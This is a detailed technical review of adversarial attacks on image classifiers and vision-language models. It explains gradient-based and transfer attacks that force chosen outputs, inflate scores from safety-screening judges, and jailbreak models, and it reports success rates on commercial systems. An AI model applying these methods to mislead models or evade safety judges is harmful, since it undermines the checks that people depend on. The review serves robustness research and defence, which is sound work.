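Their program goes through a set of images in turn. If adding the current *v* changes an image's label, the program skips that image. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image over the boundary to another label, adds this change to *v*, and projects the sum back into the budget. It makes several passes, until *v* changes enough of the labels. Adding *v* to a new image then requires no gradient or further computation.

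The team used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to find a perturbation that changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a 0-to-255 scale, then tested it on 50,000 photographs not used in the search. It changed the label on 78% to 94% of them, depending on the network. These figures include any photographs the network had already mislabelled. A perturbation found with only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still changed over 30% of labels on GoogLeNet.

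Going through the photographs in a different order produced a different universal perturbation, nearly at right angles to the first. GoogLeNet gave most of the altered images one of a few labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large regions of the space of images.

### Estimating the gradient from a model's answers

An attacker without the weights cannot run backpropagation, but can still estimate the gradient by sending the model slightly different images and comparing its outputs. Estimating a single gradient of Inception v3 by changing one pixel value at a time would take at least 268,203 queries.

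Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values at once. They draw *n* patterns of random noise $u_1$ to $u_n$, add a small multiple σ of each to the image, subtract the same amount from a second copy, and compare the probabilities *P* that the model gives to the target:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[P(x + \sigma u_i) - P(x - \sigma u_i)\right] u_i$$

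Each difference shows how steeply the probability rises along one random direction. The attacker multiplies each direction by its difference, which is negative if the probability falls, and averages the results to approximate the gradient. The attacker then takes projected sign steps as before.

The attack had to make the model assign a randomly chosen label to each of 1,000 images while changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255. It succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries per image, far fewer than it would take to estimate a single gradient pixel by pixel. When the model returned only its top label and that label's probability, the success rate fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries.

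A model that returns only a label, with no probability, is harder to attack. Ilyas and colleagues started from a picture of the target and moved it towards the original image while keeping the target's label. They used the share of noisy copies that kept the label in place of the missing probability. This worked on 90% of images but took a median of 2.7 million queries. They quote a price for one commercial image-screening service of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the attack would cost about $6,500 per image, compared with about $22 when the attacker can see all the probabilities. A vision-language model that returns only text is closer to the label-only case.

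### When an attack fails on a vulnerable model

All these attacks need a gradient, measured or estimated, that indicates which pixel changes will help mislead the model. A model can lack such a gradient and still have adversarial examples close to every image. Researchers call this gradient masking, and many of them have mistaken it for a working defence.

Defensive distillation, an early defense, blocked attacks by making the gradient round to zero. It trains a network with its scores divided by a constant such as 100, then removes the division when the network is in use, which leaves the scores roughly 100 times larger than usual. If an ordinary network scores the correct label 10 higher than another label, the other label's probability is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045, times the correct label's. With scores 100 times larger, that ratio becomes $e^{-1000}$, which a computer using 32-bit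 numbers stores as zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it can't change the image. Distillation cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then computed gradients from the scores instead of the probabilities and succeeded on every image, with perturbations only slightly larger than an ordinary network requires.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partially, using a different method for each cause of masking.

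Some defences include a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The encoding's designers had found that an attack built for it left the classifier 50% accurate at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the model's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.

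Other defences add randomness, such as resizing and padding the image differently each time, so a gradient computed for one random draw may not suit the next. Attackers can solve this by averaging the gradient over many draws. This reduced accuracy under the resizing defence to 0%, compared with 32.8% under the strongest attack the defence's designers had tried. Defences that first pass the image through a long clean-up computation can make gradients vanish or explode, but attackers can approximate that computation with a simpler one or rewrite the problem to avoid it.

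Masking can also arise when no defence was intended. To run networks on cheaper hardware, developers often quantise them, rounding their internal numbers to a few levels. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that rounding has a zero derivative almost everywhere, so a heavily quantised network can look resistant to simple gradient attacks. An attacker can still compute the perturbation on the unrounded version and use it on the quantised one.

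Researchers should suspect gradient masking if one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, if an attacker without the weights does better than one who has them, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss. They should also suspect it if the attack's success rate doesn't rise with the perturbation budget, or stays below 100% when there is no limit and the attacker could replace the whole picture. Athalye and colleagues caution that masking may be present without any of these signs.

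Researchers still use such comparisons to check for gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares projected gradient descent with an attack that estimates gradients from outputs. The estimating attack was weaker on every type of model but one, and the paper concludes that this one has masked gradients. In *Fluently Lying* (2026), transfer attacks on an object detector had no effect, while full-access attacks had a strong effect, which is evidence against masking.

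### AutoAttack and what a failed attack can show

Even without masking, an attack can fail because of a poor step size or loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack so that researchers would not have to tune these choices for each model. It runs four attacks:

- Projected gradient descent on the usual log-probability loss, with a step size that starts at twice the budget and halves when progress stalls.
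- The same search with a loss that divides the gap between two labels' scores by a gap between other scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the trick behind defensive distillation has no effect on it.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using or estimating a gradient.

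An image counts toward a model's accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. One network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had 89.5% accuracy under the first attack, 35.8% under Square Attack, and 0% under each of the other two. On another network, FAB changed no correct answers, so accuracy stayed at 79.3%. Square Attack lowered that network's accuracy to 20.4%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.5%, because the other attacks succeeded on some images where Square Attack failed.

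Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, all from papers that proposed defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for every network but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The overestimates often came from tests using projected gradient descent.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but when an attack fails, a better search might still find one. Robust accuracy under any set of attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer, which is much harder to obtain for large networks. Croce and Hein's tests include one network with both bounds, a handwritten-digit classifier.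 Its designers had proved that, at a budget of 0.3, at least 93.32% of its answers on test images were correct and could not be changed. AutoAttack left it 93.96% accurate, so its true robust accuracy is between these two figures.

Most networks have no such proof, so only further attacks can tighten the estimate. RobustBench, a public ranking of more than 120 defences, lists each one's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best-known figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). There is less guidance for testing models that combine images and text. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure for detecting masked gradients that covers these models along with ordinary and randomised classifiers.

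## Attacks on vision-language models whose weights are known

An attacker who has a vision-language model's weights can compute gradients through any part of it. The attacker can therefore measure the loss either at the end, where the model scores the words of its answer, or partway through, where the vision encoder passes its vectors to the language model.

### Aiming at words or at vectors

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, measured the loss on the words. Let $t_1$ to $t_m$ be the tokens of the sentence the attacker wants and *q* the user's question. The attacker minimises

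$$-\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log P(t_l \mid t_1, \dots, t_{l-1}, q, x + \delta)$$

Each term is small if the model assigns a high probability to a wanted token, given the image, the question and the wanted tokens before it. The attacker supplies those earlier tokens, so one run of the model scores the whole sentence. In an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces the wanted sentence with a correct caption and maximises the sum.

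The encoder objective ignores words. If *v*(*x*) is the encoder's output for an image and $x_t$ is a picture of the scene the attacker wants, the attacker minimises

$$\|v(x + \delta) - v(x_t)\|_2^2$$

Zini and colleagues used this distance, averaged over the vectors' entries. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, instead maximised the inner product of the two outputs. They also tried replacing the target picture with a caption, using an image-text encoder such as CLIP.

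The word objective can force an exact sentence, including one that describes no scene, such as "Please reset your password". But the attacker computes the pixel change for a particular question, and it may fail on another. The encoder objective uses neither the question nor the language model. It lets the attacker choose the gist of a scene but not the model's exact wording, though the effect can last through a conversation. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the open model MiniGPT-4 kept answering follow-up questions as if the image showed the attacker's scene.

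Attacking the encoder alone also takes less memory and time. On a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, Zini and colleagues used 13% to 16% of the memory to attack the encoder, compared with 44% to 47% for the full model. Altering an image to mislead Qwen2.5-VL took about 100 seconds through the encoder, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The gap widens as the language model grows, because the encoder can stay the same. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen uses the same encoder, which makes up only 0.9% of the model, so attacking it takes no more memory or time.

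### From "stop" to "go"

The traffic-light example from NVIDIA is about the simplest case of the word objective, because the wanted answer to "should I stop or go?" is a single token, "go". The two scores changed as follows:

| Step | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

The score for "go" overtakes the score for "stop" between steps 4 and 8. Over the whole run, the "go" score rises by 1.9 points and the "stop" score falls by 7.6. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so lowering the "stop" score helps the attack as much as raising the "go" score by the same amount.

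A wide gap between the two words' scores does not guarantee that the model answers "go", because it picks the highest-scoring token in its vocabulary and a third word could still score higher. None did in this case, perhaps because the prompt lists "go" as an option. NVIDIA then replaced "go" with "eject" in the loss, and the model answered "eject". A program built to handle two answers would have received a third that its designers may never have considered.

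### Exact sentences at 1/255

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They ran 500 steps of the version of projected gradient descent used in AutoAttack, limiting pixel changes to 1/255 or 4/255. People in the viewing tests did poorly at spotting changes of 1/255.

The untargeted attack lowered the model's CIDEr score, which measures how well a caption's phrases overlap with captions written by people. On 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, the score fell from 84.0 to 9.6 with a budget of 1/255 and to 1.7 with a budget of 4/255. Shuffling the human captions among the photographs gives about 3.0, so at 4/255 the model did worse than captions picked at random. It described a herd of grazing horses as a giraffe drinking from a bucket at 1/255 and as a pitbull getting a flu shot at 4/255. Its accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions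 about photographs, fell from 34.7% to 1.9% at 1/255.

The targeted attack counted as successful only if the model's output contained the exact sentence:

| Wanted sentence | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.7% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.0% | 83.8% |

The longer sentence is harder to produce because the target token must be the most likely one at every position. But an attacker who ran more steps would probably succeed more than 4.0% of the time, since 500 steps were the most that Schlarmann and Hein could run in the larger experiment. In a separate test on 100 photographs at 1/255, the success rate for targeted attacks was zero after 10 steps, 12% after 100, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Spoiling a caption takes far fewer steps, and 10 were enough to cut the CIDEr score to 38.6.

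OpenFlamingo can also take a few example images with captions before the image it has to describe. When the attacker could also alter four such examples, the success rate for the password sentence at 1/255 rose from 53% to 86%.

### Matching a picture or a caption

In their 2023 experiments, Zhao and colleagues paired photographs from ImageNet with randomly chosen captions and used a budget of 8/255. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a target picture for each caption. A hundred gradient steps took less than a second per image.

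With full access to the encoder, both attacks worked: altering photographs to match a target caption directly, and altering them to resemble pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the caption. On one CLIP encoder, the original photographs had an average match score of 0.14 with the target captions, and the generated pictures scored 0.31. Photographs altered to resemble those pictures scored 0.30, and photographs altered to match the captions directly scored 0.57.

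The high score did not carry over to other models. Zhao and colleagues showed the altered photographs to several open vision-language models, treating their weights as hidden, and asked what each image contained. They then used CLIP text encoders to measure how similar the reply was to the target caption:

| Model | Original photograph | Caption matched | Picture matched | Picture matched, then queries |
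|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The last column adds a stage in which the attacker estimates gradients from the model's replies to noisy copies of the image. The values are similarity scores, not success rates. Unrelated replies already score about 0.4, so the shift on MiniGPT-4 is modest, and LLaVA's scores hardly changed until the query stage. Matching a picture worked at least as well as matching the caption on all three models, although it scored much lower on the encoder itself. Zhao and colleagues suspect that caption matching overfits to the encoder used in the attack.

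### The encoder attack on newer models

Zini and colleagues returned to the encoder objective in 2026 with full access, 50 steps and larger budgets. The success of their targeted attacks, which aimed at a description matching a randomly chosen photograph, varied a great deal from model to model:

| Model | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
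| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

A budget of 0.05 is about 13/255, and 0.20 is 51/255, which anyone would see. Phi-3.5-Vision may be highly robust to targeted attacks, as Zini and colleagues say, but the evidence is thin. Untargeted attacks changed the meaning of its descriptions 93% of the time at the smallest budget, so its encoder is easy to disturb. The success rate of targeted attacks stayed flat as the budget quadrupled, which suggests the search may have been poor, and 50 steps is few compared with the OpenFlamingo experiments. Encoders also differ in which internal layers they expose, so the attack may have aimed at vectors that matter less to Phi's language model.

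Zini's team showed that attacking the encoder is fast, but their comparison of running times does not show that full-model attacks are weak. Although the full-model attack on Qwen2.5-VL did not succeed within 20 minutes, the same kind of attack made OpenFlamingo, a larger model, produce exact sentences with a much smaller budget.

### Two perturbations for many sets of images

People often give a model several images at once, and an attacker may control only some of them, such as the advertisements on a web page. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) computed universal perturbations for this case. With full access to Mantis-CLIP, an open model built for questions about several images, they optimised two perturbations over 17,000 training examples with a budget of 12/255.

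The loss has five parts. The first lowers the probability of the correct answer. The second pushes the language model's internal vectors away from their values for clean images, and the third does the same to its attention, the weights that set how much each token draws on the others. The fourth makes the tokens of text and clean images draw more heavily on the altered images, so that the disturbance spreads to the clean images too. The fifth weakens the link between an image and its label in the prompt, such as "image 1", so that the attack works wherever the altered images appear. With all five parts, the attack succeeded on 73.4% of one benchmark's questions, against 67% to 69% for versions with only three.

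Under the new attack, Mantis-CLIP answered an average of 71.9% of questions wrongly across five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% under the strongest earlier attack. Six other models, whose weights were not used to compute the pixel changes, answered between 71.9% and 79.9% wrongly.

These figures count wrong answers, so they probably include questions the models would have missed anyway. That would explain how an attack could score higher on other models than on the one it was computed for. On NLVR2, which asks whether a statement about two photographs is true, guessing gives 50% wrong answers, and the average under attack was 59.7%. The method beat earlier attacks on the same questions by about 20 points, which is better evidence that it works.

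### Models that judge images

Developers also use vision-language models to grade pictures, for instance to rank image generators or screen out unsafe content. This gives someone who submits a picture a reason to raise its score. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that try to do this in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, using a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps.

The attack combines two objectives. It breaks a description of the wanted content into simple questions and raises the probability that the model answers "Yes" to each. It also moves the model's internal vectors towards their average for pictures that judges score highly. These vectors come from inside the language model, so the gradient has to pass through part of that model as well as the encoder.

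VQAScore, one of the judges, scores a picture by the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what its description says. With LLaVA-1.5 as the model, changing the pixels to make "Yes" more likely raised the average score of 750 generated pictures from 63.0 to 98.6 out of 100. Changing them to make the model output the whole description raised it only to 79.8. Wang and colleagues explain that a long target spreads the gradient over many tokens, while a single "Yes" gives it one clear direction.

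The comparison favours "Yes" because VQAScore measures the probability of "Yes". Judges that write out a rating are a harder test. The attack raised scores from three such judges by only 0.7 to 4.0 points on LLaVA-1.5, but by 11 to 13 points on Qwen2.5-VL. Pictures computed on Qwen2.5-VL raised scores from GPT-5, a closed commercial model, by less than one point.

The attack had larger effects on unsafe pictures. With a short prompt asking for a safety rating, Qwen2.5-VL's average score for 750 of them rose from 27.9 to 83.3. For another judge, the question was whether the picture contained harmful content, so "No" was the safe answer. Its safety scores rose from 46.5 to 86.2, but they would have fallen if the perturbation had simply made "Yes" more likely whatever the question. This suggests that the attack, which used questions drawn from descriptions of harmless scenes, changed what the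 model found in the picture. According to earlier work that Zini and colleagues review, altered images have also weakened models' trained refusals of harmful requests.

### Why pixels are easier to attack than words

An attacker could alter the user's question instead of the image, but this is much less convenient because text can't change gradually. The attacker has to swap one token for another, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change. One simple method is to try every token in the vocabulary, which takes about 50,000 runs of the model for each position in the text, whereas one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel.

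An image also has far more pixels than a question has words. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) reports that questions in VQAv2, a widely used set of questions about photographs, average about six words. Choosing six tokens freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 94 bits of choice. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image can take up to 17 settings, which gives about 615,000 bits in total.

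Most pixels in a photograph could be slightly lighter or darker without making the picture less plausible, and nobody checks them one by one. People do read a question word by word, however, so even one odd word makes it look wrong.

### How many values it takes to force a word

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) tested how much the number of perturbed values matters in text-only language models. These models first convert each token into a vector. Fort used gradients to search for a perturbation to the vectors of the first few tokens that would make the model continue with a chosen string of random tokens. This is similar to attacking an image, because many vision-language models process an image as a sequence of vectors.

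The experiments varied how many input values the attacker controlled and how long an output the attack had to produce. For each number of controlled values, they measured the output length at which half of the attempts succeeded. This length grew in proportion to the number of vectors the attacker controlled. Controlling a random half of the entries in each vector had the same effect as controlling half as many vectors.

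| Model | Values in one vector | Output tokens forced per vector | Values needed per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |

Forcing one token takes between 15 and 24 input values in each of the four Pythia models tested, even though the models differ fortyfold in size. Microsoft's Phi-1 requires about twice as many.

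Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by swapping tokens, trying the whole vocabulary at each position. Each swapped token forced only about 0.12 output tokens, so forcing one output token took about eight swaps. Controlling a token's vector was some 200 times as powerful as controlling the token itself, but a vector of 512 values with 16 bits each holds about 525 times as many bits as a choice of one token. Per bit, the text attack was 2.6 times as efficient, which Fort attributes to the model's training on tokens rather than on arbitrary vectors. In this experiment, continuous inputs gave the attacker an advantage because they had more bits to set, even though each bit had less effect.

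The results only partly support the idea that adversarial examples arise because inputs have many more dimensions than outputs, though Fort takes them as support for it. He put no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the experiment measures how much output an attacker can dictate with a given number of input values, and provides little evidence about why tiny changes are enough. We should also expect some growth with the number of values under any explanation, because an attacker can't dictate more bits of output than they control at the input.

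The OpenFlamingo results show that the size of the allowed pixel changes matters separately from the number of values an attacker controls. At 20 values per token, a 224 by 224 image would have enough values to force more than 7,000 tokens, though an attacker can set the language model's vectors only indirectly, through the encoder. Yet with changes limited to 1/255, an eight-word sentence appeared for only 4% of photographs. Raising the limit to 4/255 increased the rate to 84%, although the number of values was the same.

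## Attacks that carry over to models whose weights are hidden

An attacker who cannot see a commercial model's weights can still use a transfer attack, by computing the pixel changes on open encoders. Early methods almost never made a commercial model describe the scene the attacker had chosen, but the best methods of 2026 usually do if they can change each pixel value by as much as 16/255 of its full range.

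### Matching a target picture in several encoders

The attacker starts with a source photograph *x* and a target photograph $x_t$, which shows the scene the hidden model should describe. The aim is to make open encoders produce similar vectors for the two. With *M* encoders $f_1$ to $f_M$, the attacker looks for a perturbation within the budget that maximises

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(f_m(A(x + \delta)),\ f_m(B(x_t))\big)$$

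Here *A* and *B* are random crops, which the attack program draws afresh at every step and enlarges to the full image size.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple version called M-Attack. Each step cuts out a random rectangle covering between half and all of the altered image, enlarges it, and runs it through three CLIP encoders. It then averages the three similarities to the target, computes the gradient for the pixels, and updates them as in projected gradient descent, with a step size of 1/255. The attack takes 300 steps.

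The crops and the extra encoders both make the perturbation less likely to depend on quirks of one network. Cropping shifts the picture relative to the encoder's grid of patches, so the optimization steps do little to strengthen a pattern that works only in one exact position. Averaging over encoders favours patterns that affect all of them.

Li and colleagues tested these choices separately. Without cropping, the altered images came closest to their targets in the surrogates' vectors but misled commercial models least often. As in the 2023 experiments with caption matching, a high score on the surrogate was a poor predictor of transfer. Cropping the altered image was essential, while cropping the target made little difference. Shifting or rotating the altered image also worked fairly well, but varying its colours did not. Using one encoder instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

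### From AttackVLM to O-Attack

The 2023 method of Zhao, Pang and colleagues, usually called AttackVLM, uses a single encoder to compare the whole altered image with a target picture. Li and colleagues found that it succeeded on at most 2% of images against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even when each pixel value could change by up to 16/255 of its range. By a lenient criterion, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

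FOA-Attack, also from 2025, compares parts of the two pictures as well. It groups the patch vectors of each picture into clusters and pairs the two sets of clusters by optimal transport, a method for matching two collections so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible. The altered image must therefore resemble the target in its details as well as its overall content. Two attacks from 2026 extended these ideas. M-Attack-V2 compares several crops at every step, and MPCAttack adds encoders trained in other ways, including DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions.

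O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack but draws on more of their layers. Earlier attacks compared only the vectors from the final layer. Nie's team measured how similarly different layers arrange the same 1,000 images and captions, and found that several late layers linked images with captions about as well as the last one did. In some comparisons, an earlier layer of CLIP also resembled a target model's encoder more closely than CLIP's final layer did.

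The attack differs from M-Attack in four ways:

- It compares the pictures at several late layers: the last 15 in the largest CLIP and the last four in each of the others.
- It uses captions too, pulling the image towards descriptions of the target and away from descriptions of the source.
- It switches off a small random share of the encoders' internal signals at each step, so that the perturbation never faces exactly the same network twice. The maximum share rises during the run, from 10% to 15% in the largest encoder and from 5% to 10% in the others.
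- It draws ten crops per step, which with three encoders gives 30 similarity scores. It then maximises their mean minus a multiple of their variance.

The variance term favors perturbations that score similarly on all the encoders. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three encoders, and another scores 0.6 on all three. Both average 0.6, but the second ranks higher because its scores have no variance. It is also more likely to work against a fourth encoder that the attacker cannot inspect.

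On six commercial models at 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on an average of 39.7% of images. A version of O-Attack with only the agreement term reached 59.8%, and the full attack reached 81.4%. Removing captions from the full attack lowered its success rate to 64.2%, and removing the random switching lowered it to 71.2%. Some of the gain over M-Attack may come from heavier computation, since ten crops take more computation than one, but that can't explain all of it, because M-Attack-V2 and FOA-Attack both took longer than O-Attack and did worse. O-Attack needs about four minutes per image on a single consumer graphics card.

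### Results on commercial models

Nie and colleagues paired 1,000 source photographs with 1,000 targets and showed the altered images to ten commercial models. These are the success rates at 16/255:

| Attack | Average of ten models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 36.2% | 29.1% | 42.8% | 38.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 44.0% | 35.0% | 50.2% | 48.3% |
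| MPCAttack | 64.6% | 43.5% | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 65.5% | 46.5% | 76.4% | 66.7% |
| O-Attack | 77.1% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% |

Across the ten models, O-Attack's rates ranged from 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on xAI's Grok 4.3. Some of the ten, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are their makers' smaller, cheaper models. On 14 other widely used models, the rate averaged 81.7% and was lowest, at 49.2%, on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite.

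The attack also makes models answer specific questions less accurately, though the attacker computes the perturbation without knowing the questions. On VQAv2 questions, it lowered the average accuracy of six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1%. M-Attack lowered accuracy to 29.3%, even though it seldom produces the chosen description.

Success depends heavily on the budget. The averages for six commercial models were:

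| Budget | M-Attack | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.2% | 34.3% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 29.7% | 60.2% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 39.7% | 69.7% | 81.4% |

With pixel changes of up to 8/255, O-Attack's success rate ranged from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen 3.5. At 4/255, M-Attack was tested on older models and, by the lenient criterion, succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-4o, 11% on Gemini 2.0 and 1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker with full access to the model needs much smaller pixel changes, as the OpenFlamingo experiments at 4/255 showed.

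Most headline results for transfer attacks use a perturbation budget of 16/255, at which people can often see the changes if they look for them. The claim that these attacks succeed on most images therefore applies to a larger budget than the claim that the changes are imperceptible. At 8/255, where viewers miss more of the changes, the best of these attacks still worked on nearly half the images, which is enough to matter to anyone who relies on a model to read untrusted images.

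### What counts as a success

To score an attack, Nie and colleagues ask the attacked model to describe both the altered image and the target photograph. A second language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counts as a success. They instruct this rater to ignore differences in wording and minor detail, and to give 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or lack details. O-Attack's average score on the ten models was 0.648, so a typical result has the right subject and some wrong details.

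An answer can pass the test even when the model has detected parts of the original picture, or that something is wrong with it. In one example, the source showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field. Claude described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top, and Qwen 3.5 called the scene surreal and digitally manipulated. In another, the answer described geese from the target swimming beside a colourful dock that seems to derive from the toy fire engine in the source.

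When Nie's team raised the threshold towards 0.9, success rates on many models approached zero. But even at the original threshold, unrelated descriptions almost never pass, since an older attack called COA, tested on the same pictures, scored only 0.6% on the ten commercial models.

Li and colleagues set the similarity threshold for success at 0.3, which on the scale used for O-Attack would admit descriptions that share only a general theme. They also listed several keywords for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the description. For GPT-4o, 82 of the 100 images matched at least a quarter of their keywords, 54 matched at least half and 13 matched all of them. Under the similarity threshold, 95 images counted as successes, so at least 13 of those matched fewer than a quarter of their keywords. The title's "over 90% success rate" is therefore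 hard to compare with O-Attack's 77.1%, which came from newer models and a stricter test.

### Tests on newer models

New versions soon replace the models in these tests, and they might lack the weaknesses an attack depends on. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, August 2026) reports tests on five commercial models that were then recent. Its attack, IAU-FOA, extends FOA-Attack by letting poorly matched clusters go partly unpaired and by computing the perturbation on copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance. In a smaller test on six models, leaving out the brightness and colour changes cut the success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%.

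These are the results at 16/255, with a score of at least 0.5 counting as success:

| Model | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The same attack had succeeded on 69.6% of images with GPT-5.5, 82.2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 77.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its success rate was therefore 7 to 14 percentage points lower on OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models, but no lower on Google's. All three companies have released further models since, so current rates may differ.

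Two groups tested M-Attack, FOA-Attack, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and comparing their results shows roughly how far to trust any one figure. Jia and colleagues got lower rates in all twelve cases, by up to 16 points, although they gave most of the attacks more surrogates. Neither group tested the other's newest attack, and the discrepancies are too large to tell which of the two new attacks is stronger. There is much firmer evidence that both work well on models from several companies.

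### More reasoning gives no reliable protection

Nie and colleagues found that having a model write out its reasoning before it answers did not consistently reduce O-Attack's success, although reasoning could give the model a chance to notice contradictions in an odd picture. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort.

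A six-point rise on one model is weak evidence that reasoning makes models easier to mislead, but the lack of any clear benefit fits earlier results. Li and colleagues found attack success rates of 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35% on its reasoning version, and 94% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text, while both versions of a model probably share the same vision components. If the encoder's vectors resemble those of a market scene, the model will reason about that scene even when the image shows something else.

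### Why images that break refusals rarely transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extensive negative result. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with requests it should refuse. Using more than 40 open models, the team looked for a single image that would make a model give useful answers to many harmful requests. They adjusted the image using the gradient through the whole model, to make the wanted answers more probable, and set no limit on how much the pixels could change.

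The images always worked on the model they were computed for, usually within 500 steps. They had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. An image computed against eight models at once worked on all eight, about as quickly as an image computed against one, but still did not work on a ninth.

Attacks transferred only between closely related models. When models started from identical parts and differed only in some added training data, the score for harmful and helpful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Images also worked on later training stages of the same model, but less well as training went on. An attack built on eight closely related surrogate models worked nearly as well on most of the remaining related models. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they failed to find transferable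 jailbreaks despite serious effort, but do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

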